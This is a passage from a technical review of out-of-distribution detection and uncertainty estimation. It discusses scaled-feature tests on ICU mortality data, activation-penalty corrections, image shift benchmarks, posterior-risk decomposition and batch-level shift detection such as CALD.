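In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) introduced a test of this kind for medical records. Their models predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours. The records come from two public collections, MIMIC-III from a Boston hospital and eICU from hospitals across the United States. The 588 input features are six statistics (minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skewness and number of measurements) computed over seven time windows for each of 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pH.

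To imitate extreme or corrupted values, they picked one feature at random, multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 in every test record, and measured how well each model's uncertainty separated the altered records from the originals. They averaged the AUROC over 100 features. For most models, including ordinary trained ensembles and dropout, the AUROC fell as the factor grew and ended far below 0.5, so the models became more certain as the records became more abnormal.

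Four methods did not follow the trend. Two of them, an autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis (a linear model of how the inputs are distributed), do not use mortality predictions. The other two are a mean-field Bayesian network and an "anchored" ensemble, which pulls each member towards different random weights. The Bayesian network's success is doubtful, because it predicted deaths on eICU with an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.84 for an ordinary network. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that it detected the altered records because it had fitted the data badly.

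*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) repeated the test on a larger scale, with 54,826 eICU patients and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston collection. It compared seven detectors that model the inputs alone with 17 that use a trained classifier. Each of the 17 ran on three kinds of network: a plain feed-forward network, a ResNet, which adds shortcut connections between layers, and a transformer, whose attention layers relate the features to one another. The researchers multiplied 100 features by 10, 100 and 1,000 and averaged the results over five training runs. The table gives some of the AUROCs on eICU.

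| Detector | Network | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | None | 0.844 | 0.894 | 0.905 |
| Autoencoder | None | 0.805 | 0.884 | 0.900 |
| Mahalanobis distance | ResNet | 0.744 | 0.889 | 0.913 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Transformer | 0.599 | 0.795 | 0.875 |
| MaxProb | Plain | 0.405 | 0.271 | 0.142 |
| MaxProb | ResNet | 0.494 | 0.351 | 0.168 |
| MaxProb | Transformer | 0.509 | 0.558 | 0.713 |

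The detectors that measure distance or reconstruction error improve as the factor increases, while MaxProb gets steadily worse on two of the three networks. Most other detectors that rely on the classifier's output behave like MaxProb. The choice of network matters as much as the choice of score. The transformer predicts mortality most accurately, but the Mahalanobis distance works better on the ResNet than on the transformer at every factor.

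### Real patient groups and other hospitals

Both studies also used real records as OOD inputs. In one test they trained detectors on one group of patients and treated the rest as OOD, and in another they trained on one collection and tested on the other. The next table shows how some detectors trained on MIMIC-IV performed in the 2023 study. For the care-unit column, the training patients all entered through the cardiovascular unit, and for the age column they were all older than 70. A flow is a density model that learns to transform the data into a normal distribution.

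| Detector | One feature ×1,000 | eICU patients | Other care units | Aged 70 or under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.866 | 0.998 | 0.794 | 0.568 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.869 | 0.992 | 0.735 | 0.553 |
| Flow | 0.757 | 0.874 | 0.318 | 0.516 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ResNet | 0.854 | 0.997 | 0.740 | 0.554 |
| MaxProb, plain network | 0.218 | 0.134 | 0.660 | 0.524 |
| MaxProb, transformer | 0.629 | 0.661 | 0.776 | 0.534 |

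Results on the scaled records predict the cross-collection results quite well. The autoencoder, the local outlier factor and the Mahalanobis distance do well in both tests, and MaxProb on the plain network does much worse than chance in both. This agreement weakens when the models train on eICU. MaxProb on the plain network then scores 0.512 on the Boston patients, about the same as guessing, but 0.142 on records scaled by 1,000. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that models trained on eICU avoid the worst overconfidence because its data come from a greater variety of hospitals.

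How well a detector identifies scaled inputs is almost no guide to how well it identifies the patient groups. No detector did much better than chance on the age split in either collection, and the results for men and women were equally poor. On other care units, MaxProb on the transformer nearly matched the autoencoder. The flow fell to 0.318 on those units, although the same kind of flow separated the two collections perfectly when trained on eICU.

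Ulmer and colleagues found the same contrast. The input-only detectors separated the two collections best, and a two-dimensional map of the records showed hardly any overlap between them. But all the methods failed on nearly every patient group. The exception was newborns in MIMIC-III, who differed from the other patients there in 70% of features by a statistical test of the means, the largest share of any group in that dataset. This share does not reliably predict whether a group will be detected, because planned admissions in eICU differed in 81% of features and were not detected. With thousands of patients, a small difference between averages is statistically significant even when the two groups almost completely overlap.

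The groups that were easiest to detect were not consistently the ones in which the models predicted deaths worst. Most networks trained on one collection reached a mortality AUROC of 0.87 on the other, at least as good as on their own test patients, although the collections were easy to tell apart. Emergency admissions in MIMIC-III were barely detectable as a group, yet when the researchers withheld them from training, the networks' AUROC fell from about 0.85 to between 0.71 and 0.75. Newborns, however, were detectable, and most models did rank their risk of death worse than chance.

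### Why confidence can rise with distance

A network of ReLU units, which output max(0, z), becomes linear far enough out in any direction. Suppose one feature takes the value s while the others stay fixed. The input z to each first-layer unit is linear in s, so it crosses zero at most once. Beyond the last of these crossings, each first-layer unit is either off or linear in s. The inputs to the next layer are then also linear in s, and the same argument applies to each later layer. Because the network has finitely many units, no unit switches on or off beyond some value of s, and the logit is a + bs.

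Suppose a two-class network has the logit 0.5 + 0.1s. For a positive logit, its confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−logit)).

| s | Logit | Confidence | MaxProb score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 10.5 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 |

An ordinary input with s = 1 thus looks far more suspicious than one with s = 100. The training data need not support the certainty at s = 100, since the slope of 0.1 may come from inputs with s between −2 and 2. A slope of the opposite sign delays the growth in confidence, and only a slope of exactly zero prevents it. With the logit 0.5 − 0.1s, confidence drops to 0.5 at s = 5 and then climbs towards certainty about the other class. This may partly explain why MaxProb on the ResNet was near chance at a factor of 10 and far below it at 1,000.

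Averaging over an ensemble helps only if the members disagree about the direction. If two networks have slopes of 0.1 and 0.05, both probabilities approach 1 and their standard deviation approaches 0, although the gap between the logits keeps growing. If the slopes are 0.1 and −0.1, one probability approaches 1 and the other 0, which is the greatest possible disagreement. Ulmer and colleagues similarly attribute the success of the anchored ensemble to its varied members, which create more regions where their predictions conflict.

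The local-ensemble score changes with s differently depending on whether it uses the gradient of the logit or of the loss. If the part of the logit's gradient in the flat directions grows in proportion to s, the logit-based score grows too. The loss-based score is the logit-based score multiplied by the MaxProb score, so in the example it rises from 0.35 at s = 1 to 1.8 at s = 10, then falls to 0.003 at s = 100. An evaluator who tested only s = 10 would miss the fall.

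The proof does not cover the transformer, because its attention layers and activation functions are not piecewise linear. But when Azizmalayeri and colleagues mapped a small transformer's confidence on a two-dimensional problem, confidence still rose with distance along some directions.

### Correcting for extreme activations

The same three researchers proposed a remedy a year later. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, prove that if a network's confidence approaches 1 as a feature grows, and its last layer is linear, at least one activation feeding that layer must grow without limit. They therefore add a penalty for large activations to whatever score f(x) a detector already uses:

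s(x) = f(x) + λ‖max(φ(x) − τ, 0)‖

Here φ(x) is the vector of activations that feed the last layer. For tabular data, the threshold τ is 1.1 times the 99.9th percentile of the activations on ID validation inputs, so the penalty is zero for most ID inputs. The weight λ is the average size of f divided by the average penalty, both measured on ID validation inputs.

If the growing activation in the two-class example equals s, with τ = 3 and λ = 0.1, the penalties at s = 1, 10 and 100 are 0, 7 and 97. The corrected scores are 0.35, 0.88 and 9.7, which puts the inputs in the right order.

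On eICU records with one feature multiplied by 1,000, the correction raised the AUROC of MaxProb on a ResNet from 0.132 to 0.936. It raised GradNorm, a gradient-based detector, from 0.072 to 0.934, and ReAct, which caps large activations instead of penalising them, from 0.761 to 0.936. The AUROCs differed widely before the correction and were almost equal after it, so nearly all of the corrected performance must come from the penalty. The formula for λ contributes to this because it divides by the average penalty on ID inputs, which is tiny, and so makes λ large. An input that clearly exceeds the threshold then ranks above almost all others, whatever its original score.

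The correction does little where overconfidence was not the problem. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance stayed at 0.936, and that of MaxProb on a transformer rose only from 0.717 to 0.735. For a ResNet trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, MaxProb's AUROC on images from other datasets rose from 0.884 to 0.887. An input that breaks a dependence between features, but whose individual values are ordinary, need not produce any extreme activation, so there is no reason to expect the correction to help much with such inputs either. Recalibrating the network's probabilities on ID data, a common treatment for overconfidence, changed the AUROC by at most 1% in any of the reported experiments.

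### Records that scaling does not move

The evaluator labels every scaled record OOD, but multiplication moves values near zero very little and leaves zeros unchanged. Researchers usually standardise features before training. If they then multiply a Gaussian feature by 10, about 16% of its values stay within two standard deviations of the original mean, because they started within 0.2 of zero. With a factor of 100, about 1.6% do.

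If researchers instead scale the raw measurements, the size of the change depends on the units. For body temperature with a standard deviation of 0.8 °C, multiplying a reading of 37 °C by ten raises it by 416 standard deviations, while multiplying the same reading in Fahrenheit by ten raises it by 616.

Ulmer and colleagues describe standardising their features and replacing missing values with means before they describe the test. This suggests that they scaled the features after standardising them, although they do not state the order. A filled-in value would then be exactly zero, and multiplying it by any factor would leave it unchanged. The 2023 study does not state the order either, but it excluded patients with missing values.

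Its results suggest that scaling left many records unchanged. At a scaling factor of 1,000, very different detectors level off at similar AUROCs, around 0.90 to 0.91 on eICU and 0.85 to 0.87 on MIMIC-IV. The following estimate is not from the paper. Suppose that a share h of the features is zero for practically every patient. Scaling such a feature changes nothing, so its AUROC is 0.5. If detection is perfect for all the other features, the average AUROC is 1 − h/2. The local outlier factor's 0.905 on eICU would then imply that h is about 0.19.

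As a check, the study also reports the reverse of TPR at 5% FPR, which is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. An unmoved feature has a false-alarm rate of 0.95, so the average on eICU should be 0.95h, or 0.18, and the reported value is 0.215. On MIMIC-IV, the same reasoning gives an h of 0.26 and a false-alarm rate of 0.25, and the reported value is 0.275. If instead every feature were zero for 19% of patients, the eICU rate would be about 0.74. The figures therefore suggest that whole columns hardly vary. These may include the number of measurements, one of the six statistics, which would be constant if data preparation gave every patient the same number of hourly values, but this is a guess.

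This suggests that detectors have less room to improve at a factor of 10 than Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue. They interpret the modest scores at this factor as showing much room for improvement, because they argue that scaling guarantees a clear difference between ID and OOD records. A rule that was given the changed feature and used only its size would reach an AUROC of (2/π)·arctan 10 = 0.937 on Gaussian features. If scaling left 19% of the features unchanged, the rule's average would be 0.854. The local outlier factor scored 0.844 without being given the changed feature.

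A detector can still beat the size rule, because a scaled value may be ordinary on its own but inconsistent with the rest of the record. When values were scaled by 10, the local outlier factor had a false-alarm rate of 0.354, below the 0.61 that the size rule would give under the same assumptions. An evaluator could avoid much of the uncertainty by leaving out constant columns and reporting how many standard deviations each altered value moved.

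### Images graded by content and appearance

Multiplying a pixel by 10 is a poor measure of how much a picture's content has changed, so image benchmarks need another measure. Many treat every image with a new label as OOD. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that this makes an "African bush elephant" OOD for a model trained on "African elephant". They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. Their Incremental Shift benchmark grades images by degree of shift.

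The grading relies on CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to give a picture and its matching text similar vectors. Long and colleagues composed texts that differed only in subject or only in style, and used them to learn a rotation of CLIP's vectors. After the rotation, one half of each vector mainly reflects content and the other half mainly appearance.

The separation of content from appearance is good but imperfect. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, classification accuracy was 67.5% using only the content half of the vector and 70.1% using the whole vector. Accuracy using only the appearance half was 7.3%, compared with 0.1% from guessing.

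For each of 11.6 million images from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, they measured the distance to the tenth-nearest ImageNet training image, separately for content and appearance. They divided each distance into eight levels, which gave a grid of 64 groups. They also generated a second set of images in 51 styles, such as stained glass and paper cut-outs, with 5,000 images in each group. All the detectors used a ResNet-50 classifier. The table shows the average change in AUROC per additional level.

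| Detector | Real: content | Real: appearance | Generated: content | Generated: appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | +0.066 | −0.022 | +0.033 | +0.017 |
| MaxProb | +0.056 | −0.020 | +0.023 | +0.002 |
| Mahalanobis distance | +0.035 | −0.020 | +0.027 | +0.029 |
| GradNorm | +0.013 | −0.006 | +0.029 | −0.007 |
| RankFeat | +0.008 | +0.008 | +0.009 | −0.010 |

Changes in content affect most detectors more than changes in style. MaxProb's AUROC on real images rose by about 0.39 from the lowest level of content change to the highest. Changes in style made most detectors slightly worse on real images but improved several of them on generated ones. Long and colleagues suggest that a moderate change in style makes the content harder to recognise, while an extreme style itself looks unfamiliar. The Mahalanobis distance responded to the style of generated images at least as strongly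 as to their content, so it may be flagging those images for their style.

Content change and appearance change are hard to separate in real photographs. The group where both are lowest has 472,201 images. The group with the highest content change and lowest appearance change has 898, and the group with the lowest content change and highest appearance change has none. The averages for different levels on one scale therefore come from different mixtures of levels on the other. The generated images fix this imbalance, but detectors can partly recognise them as artificial.

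Nearest-neighbour detection may also have an advantage because the benchmark itself measures change by nearest-neighbour distance, though in CLIP's representation instead of the ResNet's. Steinbuss and Böhm's warning about outlier generators that share a detector's assumptions applies here. Long and colleagues prefer detectors that respond strongly to content and weakly to appearance. That preference is reasonable for an object classifier, but it is the evaluator's choice and does not follow from the distances.

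### Distance moved and missing supervision

In the three-feature example, the effect of multiplying by 10 depends on which features the evaluator scales. Scaling all three values of (1, 1, 1.41) gives (10, 10, 14.14), the distant input on which the linear models make the same prediction. Scaling only x3 gives (1, 1, 14.14), where the weights (a, a, √2(1 − a)) predict 20 − 18a, which can be any number depending on a. The prediction is undetermined only for the second input, even though it is closer to the training data than the first. If x3 were not in the dataset, scaling x1 alone would give (10, 1), and a linear model's prediction would again be determined, at 11.

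The local-ensemble score for x3 grows in proportion to the perturbation. Multiplying x3 by F gives a score of F − 1, so the score is 9 at a factor of 10 and 999 at a factor of 1,000. Scaling a feature is therefore a fair test of missing supervision when the feature is redundant, but it tests only distance when the feature is independent and the model is linear. The predictions of more flexible models may differ on a distant input whether the feature is redundant or independent.

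The medical records contain many redundant features, since 42 of them summarise each measurement. If an evaluator multiplies a patient's mean heart rate by 10 and leaves the maximum alone, the mean may exceed the maximum, which is impossible. So the scaling test probably both moves inputs away from the training data and breaks the dependence between features, which may help explain why autoencoders do well on it. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could scale all 42 summaries consistently, as if the whole recording had changed, and compare the results with those for a single altered summary.

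For images, the corresponding check is to train several copies of the classifier with different random seeds and record how often they disagree in each group of the grid. If disagreement rose with the content level but did not change with appearance, the content scale could be used as a substitute for a direct measure of underdetermination. Agreement would be weaker evidence than disagreement, since the copies may all rely on the same shortcut.

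## Which inputs a detector ought to flag

A benchmark labels a test input out-of-distribution based on how the evaluator made or selected it, but that label may not match what a user wants the detector to find. A flag could mean that the input is new, that the training data don't determine the prediction, or that the prediction is wrong. These often occur together, but each can occur without the other two.

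| Example | New input | Underdetermined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 14.14) in the three-feature example, with a linear model | Yes | No | No |
| An ordinary ImageNet photograph on which two copies of ResNet-50 disagree, given to the copy that is right | No | Yes | No |
| An image from a group that Plumb and colleagues mislabelled throughout training | No | No | Yes |

Noisy targets are a more common source of errors like the last one. If a taster gives the same wine a 5 one day and a 7 the next, even the best possible prediction will often be wrong.

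Which inputs a detector ought to flag depends on what the user does after an alarm. An engineer checking for a failed sensor wants to know about inputs unlike the training data, even if the model still handles them correctly. Someone choosing which inputs to label next should look for predictions that the training data don't settle, because more labels can settle those but can't remove noise. A doctor deciding whether to overrule a prediction wants to know if it is wrong.

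### New inputs and the "wrong questions" charge

The case for flagging new inputs is that accuracy on held-out ID data is evidence only about ID inputs, so the user can't rely on it for a new input, whatever the model predicts. Recognising novelty also requires no labels. In one important case, novelty guarantees an error. If an image shows a kind of object that the classifier never learned, none of its possible answers is right.

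The main objection to flagging every new input is that many do no harm. In the hospital studies, detectors could tell two collections of patients apart almost perfectly, yet most networks trained on one collection predicted deaths in the other at least as well as in their own. A doctor who got alarms for every patient from the second collection would soon ignore them. An engineer might still want a single warning that the source of the data had changed.

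In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) take novelty as the target and argue that the usual detectors measure something else. Distance detectors measure whether an input's representation is far from the training representations, and confidence detectors measure whether the model is unsure which known label to choose. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and a classifier that has seen only in-distribution classes has no reason to learn the difference.

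In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used to detect dogs by Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. Telling the three training classes apart did not require the details that separate cats from dogs, so the network gave both animals similar representations.

Li and colleagues also tested four ImageNet classifiers on three OOD datasets. To measure how well the classifiers' representations distinguish ID from OOD images, they trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both, which a real detector would not have. Even this classifier could not clearly separate the two groups on the harder datasets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses these representations. This is a slight overstatement, since a nonlinear classifier might separate groups that a linear one cannot.

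Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant directions in the representations. Keeping only the principal components that worked best for a particular OOD dataset raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. But for one of the networks, the components that helped with one OOD dataset made detection worse on the other two. A developer who does not know which OOD inputs to expect therefore cannot choose the components in advance.

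A classifier's confidence can be low on an ID photograph that is ambiguous between two classes, and high on an OOD photograph that strongly resembles one of them. Li and colleagues argue that ensembles, larger models and training on sample outliers do not remove this mismatch between confidence and whether an input is OOD.

One could argue that these detectors are meant to warn of unreliable predictions, not to identify distributions. By that standard, a detector is right not to flag a familiar object in an unfamiliar style if the classifier recognises it. It should still flag the dogs, because the classifier has no correct label for them. Looking for underdetermined predictions might not catch them, since retrained copies of the classifier may all label a dog as a cat.

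### Underdetermined predictions that do no harm

If models that fit the training data equally well give different answers for the same input, at most one answer can be right. If 60% of these models choose one class and 40% choose another, at least 40% are wrong, whichever class is correct. This is the strongest reason to flag underdetermined predictions, but it concerns the whole set of models, and a user deploys only one.

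*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the distinction matters. The corner pixels of MNIST's handwritten digits are always black, with a value of zero. A weight that connects a corner pixel to a hidden unit is therefore multiplied by zero in every training example and doesn't affect how well the network fits the training data.

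A Bayesian network multiplies a prior distribution over its weights by the likelihood of the training data to get the posterior. The likelihood is the same for every value of the corner pixel's weight, so if the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior.

Suppose that noise lights up the corner pixels when the model is in use. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, the single best-fitting model, gives each weight its most probable value. That value is zero for a weight that the data don't constrain and whose prior peaks at zero, so the MAP solution ignores the corner pixels. The Bayesian average combines the predictions of many networks, each with different random weights for those pixels.

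For example, suppose the other pixels give a ReLU unit an input of 1, and 25 corner pixels each take the value 1. In the MAP solution, the unit still outputs 1. In the Bayesian network, if each corner weight has a standard normal prior, the corner pixels add a random amount to the input with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The unit cuts off negative values but keeps positive ones, so its average output is about 2.5, instead of the 1 it would be without the cut-off.

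Izmailov and colleagues show that the corner pixels are a special case of a problem that arises whenever the training inputs satisfy a linear relation and the model is nonlinear in its parameters. They sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so a crude approximation is unlikely to explain the results. On pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs, the Bayesian average was right 44% of the time and the MAP solution 69%, although the Bayesian average was more than five points better on ordinary photographs. On MNIST digits with added fog, one Bayesian convolutional network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks kept its accuracy above 90%. To address the problem, they propose a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs do not vary.

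A detector of underdetermination should flag a digit with lit corner pixels. The local-ensemble score would do so, because the corner weights are flat directions that affect this prediction. For a user of the MAP solution, this would still be a false alarm in practice, since the corner pixels do not affect that solution's prediction. A trained ensemble might not flag the digit if its members use weight decay, which pushes unused weights towards zero, so that they all ignore the corner pixels. Without weight decay, each member keeps its random starting weights for those pixels, and this noise can harm its predictions.

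The MAP solution is unharmed because it treats a feature that never varied in training as irrelevant. This is a good assumption for corner pixels, but it would be dangerous if the feature recorded whether a patient takes a drug that no one in the training data took. It also fails in the three-feature example. With a weak prior centred on zero, the MAP weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0.707), so the part of the input that breaks the dependence has no effect on the prediction. At (1, 1, −0.7) the prediction is 0.5, which is wrong whether x3 comes from a broken gauge or drives the target.

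### Errors and posterior risk

Flagging wrong predictions comes closest to what most users want, but no one knows the correct answer when the prediction is made. Some errors result from noise that no detector could foresee. A model can also be right by luck, so an evaluator who labels inputs by the model's actual errors would penalise a detector for warning about a lucky guess.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, address the problem of luck by averaging the error over every true function that remains plausible after seeing the training data. They call this average the posterior risk. Let â(x) be the deployed model's prediction, f(x) the unknown true function without noise, and σ²(x) the variance of the noise. For any one candidate f, the expected squared error is σ²(x) + (f(x) − â(x))². Averaging over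 all the plausible functions, whose mean at x is m(x), gives

posterior risk = σ²(x) + Var[f(x)] + (â(x) − m(x))²

The first term is aleatoric uncertainty, the error that would remain even if the true function were known. The second is the posterior variance, which measures how much the plausible functions differ. The third is the "deployment gap" between the model's prediction and the best prediction given the data. The posterior variance and the deployment gap together make up the epistemic uncertainty. Other common losses, including the log loss used for classifiers, can be split into the same three terms.

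The table applies this to the broken input (1, 1, −0.7), with no noise and an independent standard normal prior for each weight. The last column is for the case where x3 is a broken gauge, so the right answer is 2.

| Deployed weights | Prediction | Posterior variance | Deployment gap | Epistemic uncertainty | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 0 |
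| (0.5, 0.5, 0.707) | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| (0, 0, √2) | −0.99 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 8.9 |

The first model is exactly right but has the same epistemic uncertainty as the last one, which is badly wrong. Wizgall and colleagues consider this appropriate because nothing in the training data could have shown that the first model was right. These uncertainties depend on the prior. If a user knew that x3 was a redundant gauge, they would choose a prior concentrated near (1, 1, 0), and the first model's uncertainty would almost disappear.

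The deployment gap matters most when a model is too simple or has trained badly. The networks in an ensemble may then all agree on a poor prediction, so measuring risk by their disagreement would underestimate it.

### A benchmark with known uncertainty

No one knows the true prior for a real dataset, so Wizgall and colleagues use semi-synthetic data. They keep the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets, including Abalone and the white wines, and discard the original targets. For each task they then proceed as follows:

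1. Choose a prior over functions: a Gaussian process, a sum of 200 decision trees or a small Bayesian neural network.
2. Draw one function from the prior to serve as the truth.
3. Calculate its values at the training inputs and add noise with a known variance.
4. Update the same prior on these training examples, and draw 1,000 functions from the resulting posterior.
5. Use these functions to calculate the posterior variance at each test input, and add the deployment gap for each model.

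The posterior has no modelling error, because the prior used in step 4 is the one that generated the true value. Sampling could still introduce errors, so Wizgall and colleagues checked that the true value fell inside the posterior's 90% interval about 90% of the time.

They also vary which regions the training data cover. They sort each dataset's rows by Mahalanobis distance from the mean and divide them into five equal shells. Each shell supplies 20% of the training inputs in the balanced scenario. In the OOD scenario, the four inner shells supply 25% each and the outermost shell supplies none. Both scenarios use the same number of training inputs, and about a fifth of the test inputs lie in the uncovered shell.

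Unlike a gap split, this benchmark does not have to label every uncovered input OOD. If the prior favours smooth functions, the data may determine predictions fairly well at the near edge of the outer shell and poorly further out, and the calculated uncertainty reflects this. Gap splits and phepy's line task make different assumptions about how fast the target can change. This benchmark includes that assumption in its stated prior, so the consequences can be calculated.

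Combining the 13 datasets with three priors, four noise patterns and two coverage scenarios gives 312 conditions, each repeated with ten random seeds. Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods from four families: Bayesian linear regression, Gaussian processes, tree ensembles and neural networks. They ranked the test inputs by each method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty and compared this ranking with the true one.

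The rank correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. VLGP and SNGP-Het did best. VLGP uses one Gaussian process for the target and another for the noise, while SNGP-Het puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of a neural network built to preserve distances between inputs. The order of the methods hardly changed between the two coverage scenarios but changed more with the prior. Tree-based methods ranked about four places higher when the true function was a sum of trees.

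Every method's estimates agreed more closely with the posterior variance than with the full epistemic uncertainty, and only weakly with the model's squared error, excluding noise. The methods are therefore better at finding inputs where the training data don't determine the answer than at finding the model's mistakes. Evaluators who label inputs by the model's error can expect low scores even from methods that estimate underdetermination well.

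### True uncertainty and OOD detection

Li and colleagues object to using uncertainty to detect OOD inputs. Wizgall and colleagues argue that OOD detection is also a poor test of uncertainty estimates. They trained models on white wines from the benchmark and used each model's epistemic uncertainty to separate red wines from held-out white wines.

Most red wines are far from white ones, so the paper also includes a harder version of the test. In this version, the two groups are matched by Mahalanobis distance from the training data, which leaves an average of 134 wines in each. The table gives the AUROC for both versions.

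| Score | All wines | Matched by distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| VLGP | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Trained ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| True posterior variance, Gaussian process tasks only | 0.986 | 0.643 |
| Classifier trained on labelled red and white wines | 0.997 | 0.954 |

The methods ranked similarly on the full set of wines and on the main benchmark, but after matching, the two rankings had little or no relation. The matched red wines differ from the white ones mainly in unusual combinations, such as low sulphur dioxide with high acidity, and the trained ensemble detected them best. Within the white wines, however, VLGP followed the true uncertainty much more closely. After adjusting for distance, its correlation with the posterior variance was 0.90, compared with 0.37 for the ensemble.

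The true posterior variance reached an AUROC of only 0.643 on the matched wines, while a classifier trained to tell red wines from white reached 0.954. The red wines were clearly recognisable, but the data determined the predictions for many of them about as well as for the white wines, so even a perfect measure of underdetermination would get a mediocre score on this test.

Including the estimated noise in the score made detection worse for most of the neural-network methods, and one method's AUROC on all the wines fell from 0.950 to 0.619. This supports Li and colleagues' point that an ambiguous input need not be new. Wizgall and colleagues caution that the wine test involves a single shift and that the matched groups are small.

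### Harmful shift in batches

A user may care less about any one prediction than about whether the model's accuracy has dropped. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) propose CALD, a test for harmful shift, meaning a change in the data that lowers accuracy. It is designed for tabular foundation models, which take a whole training set as input and predict the labels of new rows without further training.

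CALD tests a batch of unlabelled inputs (128 in the main experiments) using a set of labelled ID examples called the anchor. It briefly trains the last part of the model, the decoder, to label the anchor correctly while contradicting the model's original predictions on the batch. It then records the loss on the anchor.

The two goals conflict when the batch is ID, because the decoder cannot easily reverse its answers on the batch without losing accuracy on similar anchor examples. The conflict is weaker when the batch has shifted, so the anchor loss ends up lower. CALD repeats the procedure on 50 batches known to be ID and raises an alarm if the new batch's anchor loss falls in the lowest 5% of those results. It therefore treats a form of underdetermination, in which the answers can change without harming the fit elsewhere, as a sign that accuracy has fallen.

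The experiments covered 14 datasets, two foundation models (TabPFN and TabICL) and 15 other detectors. Nguyen and colleagues classed a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points. By this threshold, seven datasets had harmful shifts and seven had benign ones. The table shows averages of their reported rates for some of the detectors.

| Detector | Harmful shifts: batches flagged | Benign shifts: batches left alone |
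|---|---|---|
| CALD on TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| MaxProb | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth, a gradient-based detector | 76% | 64% |
| Nearest neighbours | 86% | 14% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64% | 13% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no other detector matches CALD's balance between the two kinds of shift. The averages support this for the TabICL version, but its lead over MaxProb comes from one dataset. On Adult, a census dataset where the shift raised accuracy by 9.4 points, CALD never raised an alarm and MaxProb always did. Without Adult, MaxProb raised no alarm on 52% of benign batches, and CALD on TabICL raised none on 50%. The results may be similar because both detectors respond to the model's confidence, since Nguyen and colleagues attribute the weaker conflict on shifted batches partly to lower confidence on those batches.

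Several of CALD's false alarms also came from shifts that nearly counted as harmful. The shift in the Bank dataset lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, just under the threshold for harm, and CALD flagged at least 98% of batches. The alarms on the Diabetes dataset are harder to justify, since accuracy rose by 2.3 points and CALD still flagged at least 92% of batches.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can avoid such alarms entirely. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of older customers and 10% of younger ones. If a batch changes from an equal mix to only younger customers, accuracy stays the same, but the inputs are clearly different. CALD responds to changes anywhere in the inputs, including those that don't affect how many the model gets wrong.

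A second theorem concerns when CALD should work. If λ is the anchor loss after T training steps with learning rate η, then

E[λ_ID] − E[λ_OOD] ≥ Tη(γ − εB) − O(T²η²)

Here γ measures how strongly an ID batch interferes with training on the anchor, ε measures how much interference remains for a shifted batch, and B is a bound that depends on the model and data. The theorem guarantees a lower anchor loss for shifted batches only if ε is less than γ/B, which requires a severe shift. The condition held on none of the ten benchmarks where Nguyen and colleagues estimated it. They also measured the interference directly. It was weaker for shifted batches on nine of the ten benchmarks, as the proof assumes, which supports the mechanism but does not guarantee a lower anchor loss.

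They do guarantee a limit on false alarms when nothing has shifted. With 50 calibration batches and a 5% threshold, the limit is 0.05 + 1/51, or about 7%. This limit does not apply to the results in the table, because those experiments chose learning rates using known OOD data. Nguyen and colleagues report that a fixed learning rate gives similar average performance.

These detection rates are not comparable with those for single inputs. Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with the same spread for in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, and its AUROC on single inputs is only 0.55. Several detectors achieved about that for younger patients in the hospital data. If the inputs are independent, averaging the score over batches of 128 raises the AUROC to about 0.92. But an alarm for a batch does not show which predictions are wrong, and one bad input among 127 ordinary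 ones will probably go unnoticed.

### Harm depends on the loss

Whether a shift is harmful also depends on how the user measures error. *TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns 114 mathematical problems into tables of 2,048 rows each. A table might have columns for price, discount and tax rate, with the final cost as the target. A program calculates each target exactly, so the targets contain no noise.

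The OOD test sorts a sample of rows by target, then uses the lower 80% for training and the rest for testing. In samples of 128 rows from the 100 school-level problems, 96% of the test targets were higher than any training target, but 82% of the test rows had every main input within its training range.

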